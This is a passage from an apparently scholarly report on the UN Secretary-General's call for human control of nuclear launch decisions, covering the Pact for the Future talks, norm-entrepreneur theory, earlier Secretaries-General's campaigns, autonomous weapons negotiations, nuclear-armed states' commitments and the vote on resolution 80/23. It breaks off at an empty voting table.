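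Governments came closest to the call that month in Seoul, where nearly 100 countries attended a conference on military AI less than two weeks before the summit. Officials adopted a non-binding document with a promise to "maintain human control and involvement" for actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The United States took part. China attended but did not sign, and the organisers had not invited Russia. Many governments had therefore accepted suitable wording before the Pact was final, but two of the five nuclear-weapon States had not.

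Mwangi and her co-authors record that a session on peace and security at the summit on 22 September also discussed the growing risks of incorporating AI into nuclear command and control. Participants wanted the institutions that govern new technologies to be transparent and inclusive. The Assembly had already adopted the Pact by then, so the discussion could not change it.

### The Russian-led challenge

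Two days before the summit, *UNGA 79 special edition* (Lynch, 2024) reported that Russia and a group of other autocratic states were threatening to block the Pact. Their reasons were unrelated to nuclear launch decisions.

When the Assembly met on 22 September, Russia submitted an amendment. UN News' *Pact for the Future* explains that the amendment would have ruled out intervention in any issue of national sovereignty and put deliberation between governments first, reducing the role of civil society and business. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria backed Russia, according to Kuramitsu.

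The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, proposed that the Assembly take no action on Russia's amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to seven, according to Mwangi and colleagues. The Assembly then adopted the Pact itself without a vote.

Russia and North Korea, two of the nine nuclear-armed states, were on the losing side, but the amendment did not concern nuclear weapons or AI, so it cannot explain why the call is missing. The vote does show that the consensus rule was less absolute than it looked, since 143 governments were willing to overrule seven when the entire Pact was at risk. They would have been much less willing to risk the Pact for one new sentence about nuclear command.

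### What states adopted

The nuclear commitments are in Action 25 of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*. States warn that a nuclear war would devastate all humankind and repeat that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They express deep concern about the state of nuclear disarmament and reaffirm every country's right to peaceful nuclear energy. They then make five decisions:

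- to recommit to the total elimination of nuclear weapons;
- to recognise that removing the danger of nuclear war is the immediate goal, with general and complete disarmament as the final one;
- to honour existing security assurances, including those connected with nuclear-weapon-free zones;
- to strengthen the disarmament and non-proliferation system and take all possible steps to prevent nuclear war;
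- to seek to carry out their respective disarmament and non-proliferation obligations faster.

The promise to prevent nuclear war is the first place to look for support for the call. It applies to every state, including the four nuclear-armed states that paragraph 80 of the zero draft left out. But it does not list the steps states have in mind, so nobody can use it to show that a particular government has failed to take one.

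Action 26 covers other disarmament obligations, from chemical and biological weapons to the trade in small arms. States promise to respect the international law that applies to weapons and methods of warfare, and to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. The action does not cover how a state should control the weapons it already has.

In Action 27, on technology, states agree to take further measures against an arms race in outer space, continue the talks on autonomous weapons, help poorer countries benefit from digital technology and go on assessing military AI. They also ask the Secretary-General to keep updating them through his report on science, technology and international security. This request is minor, but it gives him a regular official document in which he could raise the call without being invited to speak.

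The Global Digital Compact, one of the Pact's two annexes, also deals with AI. Mwangi and her co-authors list its subjects, which include internet access, human rights online, data privacy and AI governance. These are mainly civilian matters, and nuclear command is not among them.

### Why the clause is missing

Three explanations are plausible: the brief never proposed such a clause, states blocked it, or states gave priority to eliminating nuclear weapons. The drafts support some of these much more than others.

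The call's omission from the brief is a good explanation for its absence from the zero draft. The co-facilitators copied the brief's recommendations closely, even keeping its requests in the same order. If Guterres had included human launch decisions in Action 1, the clause would very probably have appeared in paragraph 80, next to mistakes and miscalculation. By January 2024 he had made the call publicly twice, once in the Security Council and once in the General Assembly. But the Secretariat had given states the brief as material for the summit, and a principle from a speech was easier to overlook.

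It does not explain the next eight months. The co-facilitators regularly added things missing from the zero draft's nuclear passages, such as security assurances, nuclear-weapon-free zones and the warning about inflammatory rhetoric. Any government could have asked in the same way for a line about keeping nuclear launch decisions with humans. Guterres could have encouraged one to do so, but he seems to have made little effort. He is known to have repeated the call only once during these months, to the Arms Control Association, which had no seat at the talks.

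The suspicion that states blocked the clause rests on motive and opportunity. Under the consensus rule, a single nuclear-armed state could have kept it out, and the nuclear-weapon States helped write the passages where it would have gone. The suspicion also fits the other edits made between May and August, when negotiators removed the treaty on autonomous weapons, the norms for military AI, the words "human control" and every request that named the nuclear-weapon States. Governments that would not accept human control over conventional weapons in this text were unlikely to accept it for nuclear weapons.

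Neither the drafts nor the published accounts of the talks mention anyone proposing a clause on human control of nuclear launch decisions, so there is no sign that a state blocked one. Not all the nuclear-weapon States had a reason to object, since the United States accepted similar wording in Seoul that same month. Diplomats may have decided not to pursue a clause because they expected China or Russia to refuse it, but that would be hard to distinguish from nobody having thought of it.

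The idea that elimination took priority fits the aims of the New Agenda Coalition, which wanted disarmament and had limited bargaining power. Pressing for a rule about how to launch nuclear weapons would have used some of that power and brought abolition no closer. Some members may also have shared the worry that such a rule makes the weapons look acceptable. The coalition's later behaviour is consistent with this. In the UN General Assembly's *Towards a nuclear-weapon-free world* (2024), an October draft resolution, its six members and six other states welcomed Actions 25 and 26 because they recommitted states to elimination.

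States also cut two passages that supported eliminating nuclear weapons, the sentence that called elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use and the May draft's request for further reductions in arsenals. Practical measures for both disarmament and risk reduction disappeared, leaving broad aims that every government could interpret for itself. A clause on who may order a launch would have been one of the most specific sentences in Action 25, and states tended to cut specific language about nuclear weapons, whatever its purpose.

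The most likely account combines parts of all three. The clause was absent at the start because it was not in the brief, and it stayed absent because the states negotiating the nuclear passages had other priorities and anyone who thought of adding it could see what was happening to similar proposals. The talks were closed, so some foreign ministry may hold records showing that one government proposed the clause and another refused it, which would change this assessment. The General Assembly included a clause of this kind in a 2025 resolution, when it did not need consensus.

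## The Secretary-General as a promoter of new norms

The Charter gives Guterres no power to make governments accept his call for humans to keep nuclear launch decisions, so he has to persuade them. Political scientists use the term "norm entrepreneur" for someone who tries to persuade others to adopt a new norm. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out the idea in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), where they define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw wounded soldiers left to die at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He campaigned for rules to protect them, and governments adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864.

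### Emergence, cascade and internalisation

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs persuade a first group of states, usually by giving a problem a new name or description. They need an organisation to work from. During the cascade, other states follow quickly, often without any pressure at home, because they want to look respectable and avoid being left out. During internalisation, officials follow the norm out of habit, training or law, and hardly anyone still argues about it.

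A tipping point separates emergence from the cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink found that it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's purpose would be compromised without it. Britain and France both produced landmines, so their support in 1997 counted for more than support from a country that had never made or used them.

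If 65 governments without nuclear weapons, about a third of the UN's 193 members, endorsed the call, no launch procedure would change, because only the nine states that own the weapons can carry it out. Their support is harder to replace than it was for the landmine treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but the countries that did still cleared minefields and destroyed their stockpiles.

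Guterres's call also differs from Dunant's campaign because it mostly asks governments to keep doing what they say they already do, whereas Dunant wanted armies to change their behaviour. This makes success hard to recognise, since a government that keeps humans in charge may be doing so for reasons unrelated to the UN.

The theory has limits as a forecast. The one-third figure rests on a few cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink stress that many new norms never reach the tipping point. They also pay less attention to organised resistance. Alan Bloomfield (2016) introduced the term "norm antipreneur" for actors who defend the existing rules, and argued that they often have the advantage. In a body that works by consensus, they can block a decision simply by objecting.

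### What the office can do and what it lacks

Ian Johnstone, a legal scholar who once worked in the Secretary-General's office, applied the idea of a norm entrepreneur to the job in *The Secretary-General as Norm Entrepreneur*. The chapter appeared in Simon Chesterman's edited book *Secretary or General?* (2007), whose title refers to an old dispute over whether the office-holder is an administrator or a political leader. In an earlier article, Johnstone had argued that the office's influence comes from persuasion based on law, and that a Secretary-General is most convincing when he can show that a new demand follows from principles states already accept.

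Guterres can draw on such a principle. SIPRI notes that the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems in Geneva agreed by consensus that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. All five nuclear-weapon States take part in the group, which recorded the principle in 2019. Guterres came close to this principle at the General Assembly in September 2025, when he asked nuclear-armed states to ensure human responsibility and accountability.

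A Secretary-General can name a problem and, under the General Assembly's rules of procedure, may also propose it as an item for the Assembly's sessions. Governments expect him to speak at their meetings on it. He can also bring people together, but states set the limits. Guterres recommended the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI, and the UN launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025. States limited both bodies to non-military uses, as SIPRI points out, so the two most prominent AI institutions created in his second term have no mandate to discuss nuclear command.

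Reporting has probably been the Secretary-General's most useful tool. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked him to collect and summarise governments' views on military AI. He received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states, and published his report in June 2025. According to SIPRI, he used his own conclusions in the report to urge all states with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. The call therefore appears in an official document as well as in his speeches.

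The Assembly responded in December 2025 by scheduling three days of informal exchanges in Geneva the following June for states to share their views on the report's observations and conclusions. That put the call, along with many other topics, before diplomats who had never had to respond to a speech. States had requested the report, which gave Guterres the opportunity to make the call, but nobody had asked him to include nuclear launch decisions.

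The Secretary-General has no vote in the General Assembly or the Security Council and commands no forces. He can spend only what member states approve and pay. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that funding cuts by the Trump administration have hit the organisation hard. He also depends on the Council's five permanent members for his appointment.

That dependence is greatest in a first term, because a Secretary-General who wants a second needs the support of the same five governments again. By custom, nobody serves more than two terms. Guterres began his second in January 2022, and his earliest known version of the call dates from July 2023. The release of ChatGPT may better explain the timing, but with no reappointment to seek, he was freer to displease the nuclear-weapon States than in his first term.

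### An Agenda for Peace, 1992

The 2023 policy brief took its name from *An Agenda for Peace*, a report by Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the Egyptian diplomat who led the UN from 1992 to 1996. In January 1992, shortly after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Security Council held its first meeting of heads of state and government and asked him how the UN could become better at preventing and ending wars. He published the report that June.

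Boutros-Ghali wanted governments to place troops permanently at the Council's disposal, as Article 43 of the 1945 Charter had provided, and to supply more heavily armed units that could enforce a ceasefire. He proposed sending peacekeepers before a war began and creating a $50 million reserve fund so that missions could start quickly. He also made "post-conflict peace-building" a standard UN term for work to keep a country from returning to war.

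States adopted the less demanding parts of An Agenda for Peace, Boutros Boutros-Ghali's 1992 report. The General Assembly welcomed much of it in general language and set up a peacekeeping reserve fund of $150 million, three times what he had suggested. In December 1992 the Security Council sent peacekeepers to Macedonia, where no war had started. Of the report's ideas, peace-building lasted longest, and states created a commission for it in 2005.

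No government, including the five nuclear-weapon States, ever signed an agreement to put troops permanently under the Council. States instead listed forces they might lend, and kept the right to refuse each time. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Council decided to enlarge its mission there. None of the 19 governments that had troops on standby agreed to send them, as Boutros-Ghali recorded the following January in a supplement to his report. The United States had by then set strict conditions for supporting UN missions. In November 1996 it vetoed a second term for Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 Council members voted for him. The Americans' reasons included disputes over Bosnia, UN reform and an election at home, so the veto was not a punishment for the report alone, but later Secretaries-General could see that falling out with a permanent member might end their time in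 office.

### The responsibility to protect, 1999 to 2005

Kofi Annan, Boutros-Ghali's successor, had run UN peacekeeping during the Rwandan genocide. In September 1999, months after NATO had bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's permission, he asked the General Assembly how states should respond when a government massacred its own people. Many governments took this as a licence for powerful countries to invade weak ones. The following April, the G77, the main group of developing countries, formally rejected a "right of humanitarian intervention".

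Canada rescued the idea by setting up an independent commission, which reported in December 2001. The commission argued that each state has a responsibility to protect its own population, and that this responsibility passes to other countries when the state fails to meet it. This replaced the language of a right to intervene, and is an example of what Finnemore and Sikkink mean by describing a problem differently. The new description changed who could support the idea. African governments, whose region had suffered the worst failure, became some of its most important backers.

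Annan proposed the principle to states in March 2005. He also asked the Security Council to adopt criteria for authorising force, such as whether it was a last resort and likely to do more good than harm. At the World Summit that September, all member states accepted the responsibility to protect people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They said they were ready to act through the Council "on a case-by-case basis", but they did not adopt the criteria.

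The nuclear-weapon States accepted the text because it left them free to decide whether to intervene. The United States refused during the negotiations to accept any legal obligation to do so, and the final wording imposes none. In March 2011 the Council used the principle in authorising force to protect civilians in Libya, with Russia and China abstaining. Both later complained that NATO had used the resolution to overthrow the Libyan government. That October they vetoed a draft resolution on Syria, and within six years of every state accepting the principle, it had become much harder to invoke.

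The 2005 summit can also be compared directly with the Pact. Annan had asked the summit to strengthen nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation, and the draft included a section on both. Negotiators could not agree on the balance between them and removed the whole section, which Annan called a disgrace. Yet at the same summit, using the same report, he got every government to accept a new principle about sovereignty.

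### Ban Ki-moon's five points, 2008

Ban Ki-moon, a former foreign minister of South Korea, addressed nuclear weapons directly. In October 2008 he presented a five-point proposal in a speech in New York:

- States should negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons, through either one convention or a set of linked agreements.
- The permanent members should discuss how to keep the world secure during disarmament, and the Council should hold a summit on the subject.
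- States should bring the treaty banning nuclear tests into force and negotiate an end to the production of material for bombs.
- Nuclear-armed states should report the size of their arsenals to the Secretariat.
- All states should make progress on other weapons too, from biological weapons to missiles.

The Council held its summit in September 2009 with President Obama in the chair, and unanimously passed resolution 1887, which referred to creating the conditions for a world without nuclear weapons. Obama had announced that goal in Prague five months earlier and had his own reasons to convene the meeting, so Ban deserves at most a small share of the credit. In May 2010 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty "noted" his proposal in the final document of their review conference. "Noted" is about the weakest verb diplomats use, but the nuclear-weapon States did not block it, and a Secretary-General's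 idea now appeared in a text that all the parties had accepted.

They also agreed to encourage a standard form for reporting on their arsenals. In 2014 all five nuclear-weapon states submitted reports under common headings, but they disclosed very different amounts of information, and China gave no figure for its warheads. None of them began talks on a convention.

In July 2017, six months after Ban had left office, 122 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and the United States, Britain and France said they never intended to join. The norm against possessing nuclear weapons now had the support of well over a third of states, but no critical state had accepted it.

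### Guterres and autonomous weapons, 2018 to 2026

Guterres has campaigned longest and hardest on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which he called morally repugnant in 2018. In the 2023 policy brief, he asked states to conclude a treaty on them by 2026. He repeated the request that October in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Her organisation's role as guardian of the Geneva Conventions added authority to the appeal.

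Guterres's 2026 deadline fit the diplomatic calendar. In November 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, gave their expert group until 2026 to draft the elements of an instrument, and a review conference was due the same year. Nothing shows that the members chose the date because of Guterres, but campaigners could judge them by his deadline.

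Support grew through 2025, although some of the most important states moved the other way. SIPRI reports that 96 states attended consultations in New York that May. In September, 42 members of the convention, including nuclear-armed France and Pakistan, said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft. Most states also endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", though the United States regarded this as useful guidance, not a requirement of existing law. In December the General Assembly voted 164 to six, with seven abstentions, for a resolution encouraging the work. The United States, which had supported the previous year's resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel and North Korea, while China abstained.

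Guterres had lowered his request by the time the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* quotes his message asking delegates to "move towards negotiating" a binding instrument. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations, not finishing them.

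Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Ireland, proposed that the conference start negotiations. By midweek, 98 states, about half the UN's membership, supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention decides by consensus, and Russia had used its first opportunity to block the agenda. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines.

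Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank over the last two days:

| Stage of the talks | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Original proposal | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
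| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors about closed meetings. News agency reports support the outline of his account. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Negotiators had also weakened the Pact's commitment on military AI by replacing one verb with another.

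The nuclear-weapon States took different positions. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two European diplomats named the United States and Britain among the countries resisting binding rules, while France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal that year. The expert group will now report in 2028, more than a year after Guterres leaves office.

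*U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons* (Deeb, 2026) reports that the Secretary-General asked the Security Council for urgent negotiations on the same treaty three days after the conference ended. States that want the treaty could still negotiate it in the General Assembly or outside the UN, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, but probably without Russia and the United States.

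### When the efforts worked

Each of the four Secretaries-General got something and lost something, so it is more useful to compare individual proposals than whole campaigns.

| Proposal | Main backers among states | What it would cost the nuclear-weapon States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeping reserve fund | The Council had asked for ideas | Part of the bill | Adopted, at three times the size |
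| Troops permanently available to the Council | No major military power | Control of some of their own forces | Never happened |
| Responsibility to protect | Canada, many African and European states | Nothing automatic | Accepted by all states |
| Criteria for using force | Some of the same states | Freedom of choice in the Council | Dropped |
| Council summit on nuclear weapons | United States | A day of diplomacy and a general promise | Held in 2009 |
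| Convention to eliminate nuclear weapons | States without them | Their arsenals | "Noted" in 2010, no talks |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | 98 states by November 2026 | Some of the weapons they are developing | Talks until 2028 |

Whether the nuclear-weapon States accepted a proposal depended mostly on how much it would constrain them. They accepted proposals that left them free to decide later, and refused those that limited their own forces or their discretion in the Council. The number of supporters mattered much less. Support from 98 states was not enough to get a treaty on autonomous weapons, but a single American president was able to get a summit.

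In the successful cases, a government also took over the work. Annan's 1999 speech would probably have ended in the G77's rejection if Canada had not paid for a commission and spent years promoting its conclusions. A Secretary-General can start an argument, but he cannot propose amendments or trade one paragraph for another in a negotiation. Timing helped too. Boutros-Ghali wrote just after the Cold War, and Ban spoke shortly before Obama took office, whereas Guterres has made his demands while Russia is at war in Ukraine and its relations with the West are very poor.

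Seven proposals are too few to prove any of this, and the causes overlap, because proposals that require little of states find sponsors more easily. The outcomes are also weak evidence of what Secretaries-General caused, since some might have happened anyway.

The call would take no weapon away from anyone, so in terms of what states would have to give up, it looks much more like the responsibility to protect than like a treaty on autonomous weapons. But it concerns the permanent members' most closely guarded forces, which they have usually preferred to discuss among themselves. Acceptance may also mean little. In 2005, states embraced Annan's principle once it no longer obliged anyone to do anything in particular, and they could just as easily promise to keep "human control" of nuclear weapons without defining it.

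### Who succeeds Guterres

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and by 4 December the Security Council had not chosen a successor, so no one can yet examine the next Secretary-General's position on AI and nuclear weapons. The General Assembly appointed Guterres in mid-October 2016, eleven weeks before he took office.

The Council tests support through secret straw polls, in which each of its 15 members marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". The permanent members use red ballots, so that everyone can see whether a candidate faces a possible veto. To win the formal vote, a candidate needs nine votes and no veto. ABC News gives these results for the tenth poll, on 30 November:

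| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among the "discourage" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica, head of the UN's trade body | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates, diplomat | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana, UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has enough votes but faces two possible vetoes. Nusseibeh, who entered late, is one vote short and has one permanent member against her, down from three in the poll ten days earlier. Eight candidates are running, and diplomats expect others to enter if the deadlock lasts.

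The contest gives candidates little reason to take up the call. They have to publish a vision statement and answer governments' questions in public, as the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General* explains. But they also need the consent of the Security Council's five permanent members, the nuclear-weapon States, and are unlikely to get it by telling those governments how to run their nuclear forces. Of the four candidates, Grossi knows the subject best, since his agency inspects nuclear programmes. He also has the most permanent members against him, though the secret ballot hides their reasons.

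*What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (Massoud, 2026) points out that the Charter has no rule for a deadlock in the Council. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, has said that the Council may have to make contingency plans. Some diplomats think one of the current under-secretaries-general could run the Secretariat in the meantime. A caretaker could keep the reports and meetings going, but would be in a weak position to press nuclear-armed states for a new commitment.

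## How much the call has weighed with nuclear-armed states

Most nuclear-armed states say they already do what Guterres asks. Seven of the nine, by the count of Jensen and colleagues, have promised in some form to keep humans in control. It is much harder to find a government that made the promise because of him. Nuclear policy is secret and officials rarely explain where a sentence came from, but if the call influenced a state's commitment, it may have left traces. Four tests can help find them:

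- Timing: did the state commit itself after 18 July 2023, the date of the earliest known version of the call?
- Wording: does the commitment use the call's words, such as a "decision" that humans make and machines do not, or the limit "until elimination"?
- Credit: does the state mention the Secretary-General?
- Cost: did the state give up a system, a plan or some secrecy?

Timing can rule out the call's influence on a state's promise, since no state can follow a call that has not yet been made, but it cannot prove influence. Similar wording is weak evidence because there are few ways to say that humans should decide. The best evidence would be a government crediting the call, but governments seldom do this and sometimes do it only out of politeness. What a state gives up to keep a promise shows how much the promise binds it, whoever prompted it.

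### The commitments, state by state

| State | Date | Commitment or closest statement | After July 2023? | The call's words? | Credits Guterres? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June and July 2022, repeated October 2025 | Human political control of its weapons; human control of all critical actions | No | No | No | None |
| France | July 2022, repeated October 2025 | Human control of all critical actions | No | No | No | None |
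| United States | July 2022, repeated October 2025 | Human control of all critical actions | No | No | No | None |
| United States, with China | 16 November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | No | None |
| China | 16 November 2024 | The same joint statement | Yes | Partly | No | None |
| India | 3 November 2025 | Humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons | Yes, but its 2003 doctrine is similar | Mostly | No | None |
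| Russia | 2026 | Affirms the human role in nuclear decisions | Yes | Partly | No sign of it | None |
| Pakistan | By 2026 | Affirms human control in some form | Unclear | Unclear | No sign of it | None |
| Israel | None | No known commitment | – | – | – | – |
| North Korea | None | No known commitment; a 2022 law provides for an "automatic" strike | – | – | – | – |

No state passes all four tests, and none is known to pass the tests of credit or cost.

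The three Western nuclear-weapon States promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons before Guterres's first known call to do so, so that call could not have prompted their promises. In June 2022 the British government's defence AI strategy promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. The next month, in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly committed to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. They described this as long-standing policy. The American Nuclear Posture Review repeated the promise that October, almost nine months before Guterres's call. He could have come first only if an earlier version of the call has been overlooked, for example in his 2018 disarmament agenda.

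The American promise also has a likely domestic source. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel Congress had created, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and that it press Russia and China for the same commitment. Much of what American officials did on the issue over the next four years follows that advice.

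Guterres may have taken the idea from these governments. The United Kingdom convened the July 2023 Security Council debate a year after making its own promise. At the debate, Guterres asked members to agree on "human control and agency", which is close to the three states' phrase "human control and involvement". He did not credit them either, so the similar wording does not show which side, if any, influenced the other.

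In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on military AI that included the three states' sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and invited other governments to join. It dropped the sentence from the version it released that November, four months after Guterres first made the call, probably because most of the governments it hoped to sign up have no nuclear weapons. American policy stayed the same, but the United States evidently did not feel obliged by the call to keep the sentence.

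### The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

China is the nuclear-armed state that the call is most likely to have influenced. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said this jointly with another nuclear-armed state before. The statement came sixteen months after the first known version of the call and five months after Guterres told the Arms Control Association that all countries must agree on the principle.

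The wording also fits fairly well. Both leaders spoke of "the decision" to use nuclear weapons, as Guterres had since September 2023, while the three Western states had spoken of every critical action. The difference probably mattered to China, which accepted the narrower wording but had declined two months earlier to sign the Seoul document on military AI. According to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), that document covered all actions concerning nuclear use. China may have had other reasons for not signing.

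However, the leaders did not mention machines, algorithms or the elimination of nuclear weapons, and neither credited Guterres. American diplomacy explains the statement at least as well. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitment that the United States, the United Kingdom and France had made. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva the same month. Washington had asked China directly and could offer something in return, such as a successful summit, while Guterres was one of several people making the argument in public. At most, he may have made it slightly easier for Xi to accept the principle, because by then the UN was demanding it too.

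### India, Russia and Pakistan

India's statement comes closest to the call. On 3 November 2025 its representative told the General Assembly's First Committee that India's position was that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) shows that the representative said this while explaining why India had abstained on a resolution about human control. The statement formally passes the timing test, but the doctrine India published in January 2003 already reserved the authority to retaliate for civilian political leaders. India was probably applying an old rule to a new technology, and it did so because a vote required it to take a position.

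Russia's position has changed the most. In October 2025 it argued that the subject was not ready for a General Assembly resolution, but in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it affirmed the human role in nuclear decisions. The United States had demanded this two years earlier, and the Assembly had made a similar request in December 2025, so Russia had at least two prompts apart from Guterres's speeches. It may also simply have wanted to look responsible at a conference where it expected criticism.

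Pakistan is harder to classify. Jensen and colleagues include it among the seven states that have affirmed human control, and a committee under the prime minister already makes its nuclear decisions. Like India, it could therefore accept the principle without changing anything.

### Israel and North Korea

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. A promise about who may launch them would amount to an admission, so Israel would have to abandon a policy it has kept for decades to make even a statement that the United States could make without giving anything up. Its silence is therefore weak evidence about its launch procedures and its view of the call.

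North Korea has come closest to declaring that it would launch without a human decision. A law it passed in September 2022 provides that if an attack endangers the command and control of its nuclear forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". This could describe standing orders to officers rather than launch by computer, and the same law gives the country's leader all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. But a government that wanted its enemies to fear automatic retaliation would weaken that threat by accepting the call. North Korea and Israel are the two nuclear-armed states that have not said humans will keep launch decisions, and each would give something up by saying so.

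### What the promises have cost

No known commitment has led any of the other seven states to remove a system from service or open a procedure to outsiders. The United States, about which the most is publicly known, has meanwhile expanded its use of AI. In October 2024, a month before the meeting in Lima, General Cotton said that advanced AI gave his forces "decision advantage" and could help to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities, according to the Arms Control Association. His successor has gone further, describing AI as integral to the command's work. Neither statement conflicts with the promise that humans decide, because that promise never covered advice and analysis.

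The United States has come closest to setting a binding limit. In December 2024 Congress stated in the annual defence law that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. Future officials would find a law harder to ignore than a diplomatic statement. But this law protects an existing practice, and Congress had debated the matter since at least April 2023, when members introduced a bill against autonomous nuclear launches, three months before the first known version of Guterres's call.

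Two nuclear-armed states have recently done more on a related issue, help for people harmed by nuclear tests. This was a main topic at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which ended on 4 December 2026. According to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), ICAN's Melissa Parke pointed out that the United Kingdom had opened an inquiry into its nuclear test veterans the week before, and that France had just widened its compensation law. Parke believed that the conference had influenced both governments, though she relied mainly on timing and veterans had campaigned for years. Still, these steps cost money or expose a government to blame, and no nuclear-armed state has done anything comparable for human control of launch decisions.

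### What resolution 80/23 asked for

Governments have less control over a vote than over their own statements, which they can time and word as they choose. The best available test of the call's influence on nuclear-armed states came in autumn 2025, when Mexico asked the General Assembly to adopt a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The UN's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of 16 October, had six original sponsors, all of which belong to the prohibition treaty: Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico. Others, including Bolivia and Brazil, joined later.

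The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is resolution 80/23. It has four operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution in which the Assembly says what it wants done:

1. The Assembly "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI.
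2. It urges nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm this control and put it into practice. The policies should also establish that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States should voluntarily inform relevant forums about these measures, without prejudice to national security.
3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
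4. It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

The opening verb is unusually strong for a body that can only recommend. The paragraph names no state, so it covers all nine nuclear-armed states, while the request for published policies applies only to the five nuclear-weapon States. Earlier in the text, the Assembly takes note of affirmations by China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom, but does not mention Russia, which made Russia the most obvious target of the request. The other four still had more to publish, because a sentence in a joint statement does not explain how a government puts human control into practice.

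Resolution 80/23 goes further than most versions of the call. Guterres usually wants humans to make the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole network around that decision at all times. A government could therefore agree with Guterres and still vote against the resolution, so the vote is a better test of how far nuclear-armed states will let others define human control than of whether they want human control.

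### How the nine states voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the Assembly's record. The other 22 members did not take part. The UN's press release for the day, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, highlighted the new AI text.

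Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against and the other three abstained, as researchers at RSIS, a graduate school of international affairs in Singapore, reported in January 2026.

| State | Vote on 1 December 2025 | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
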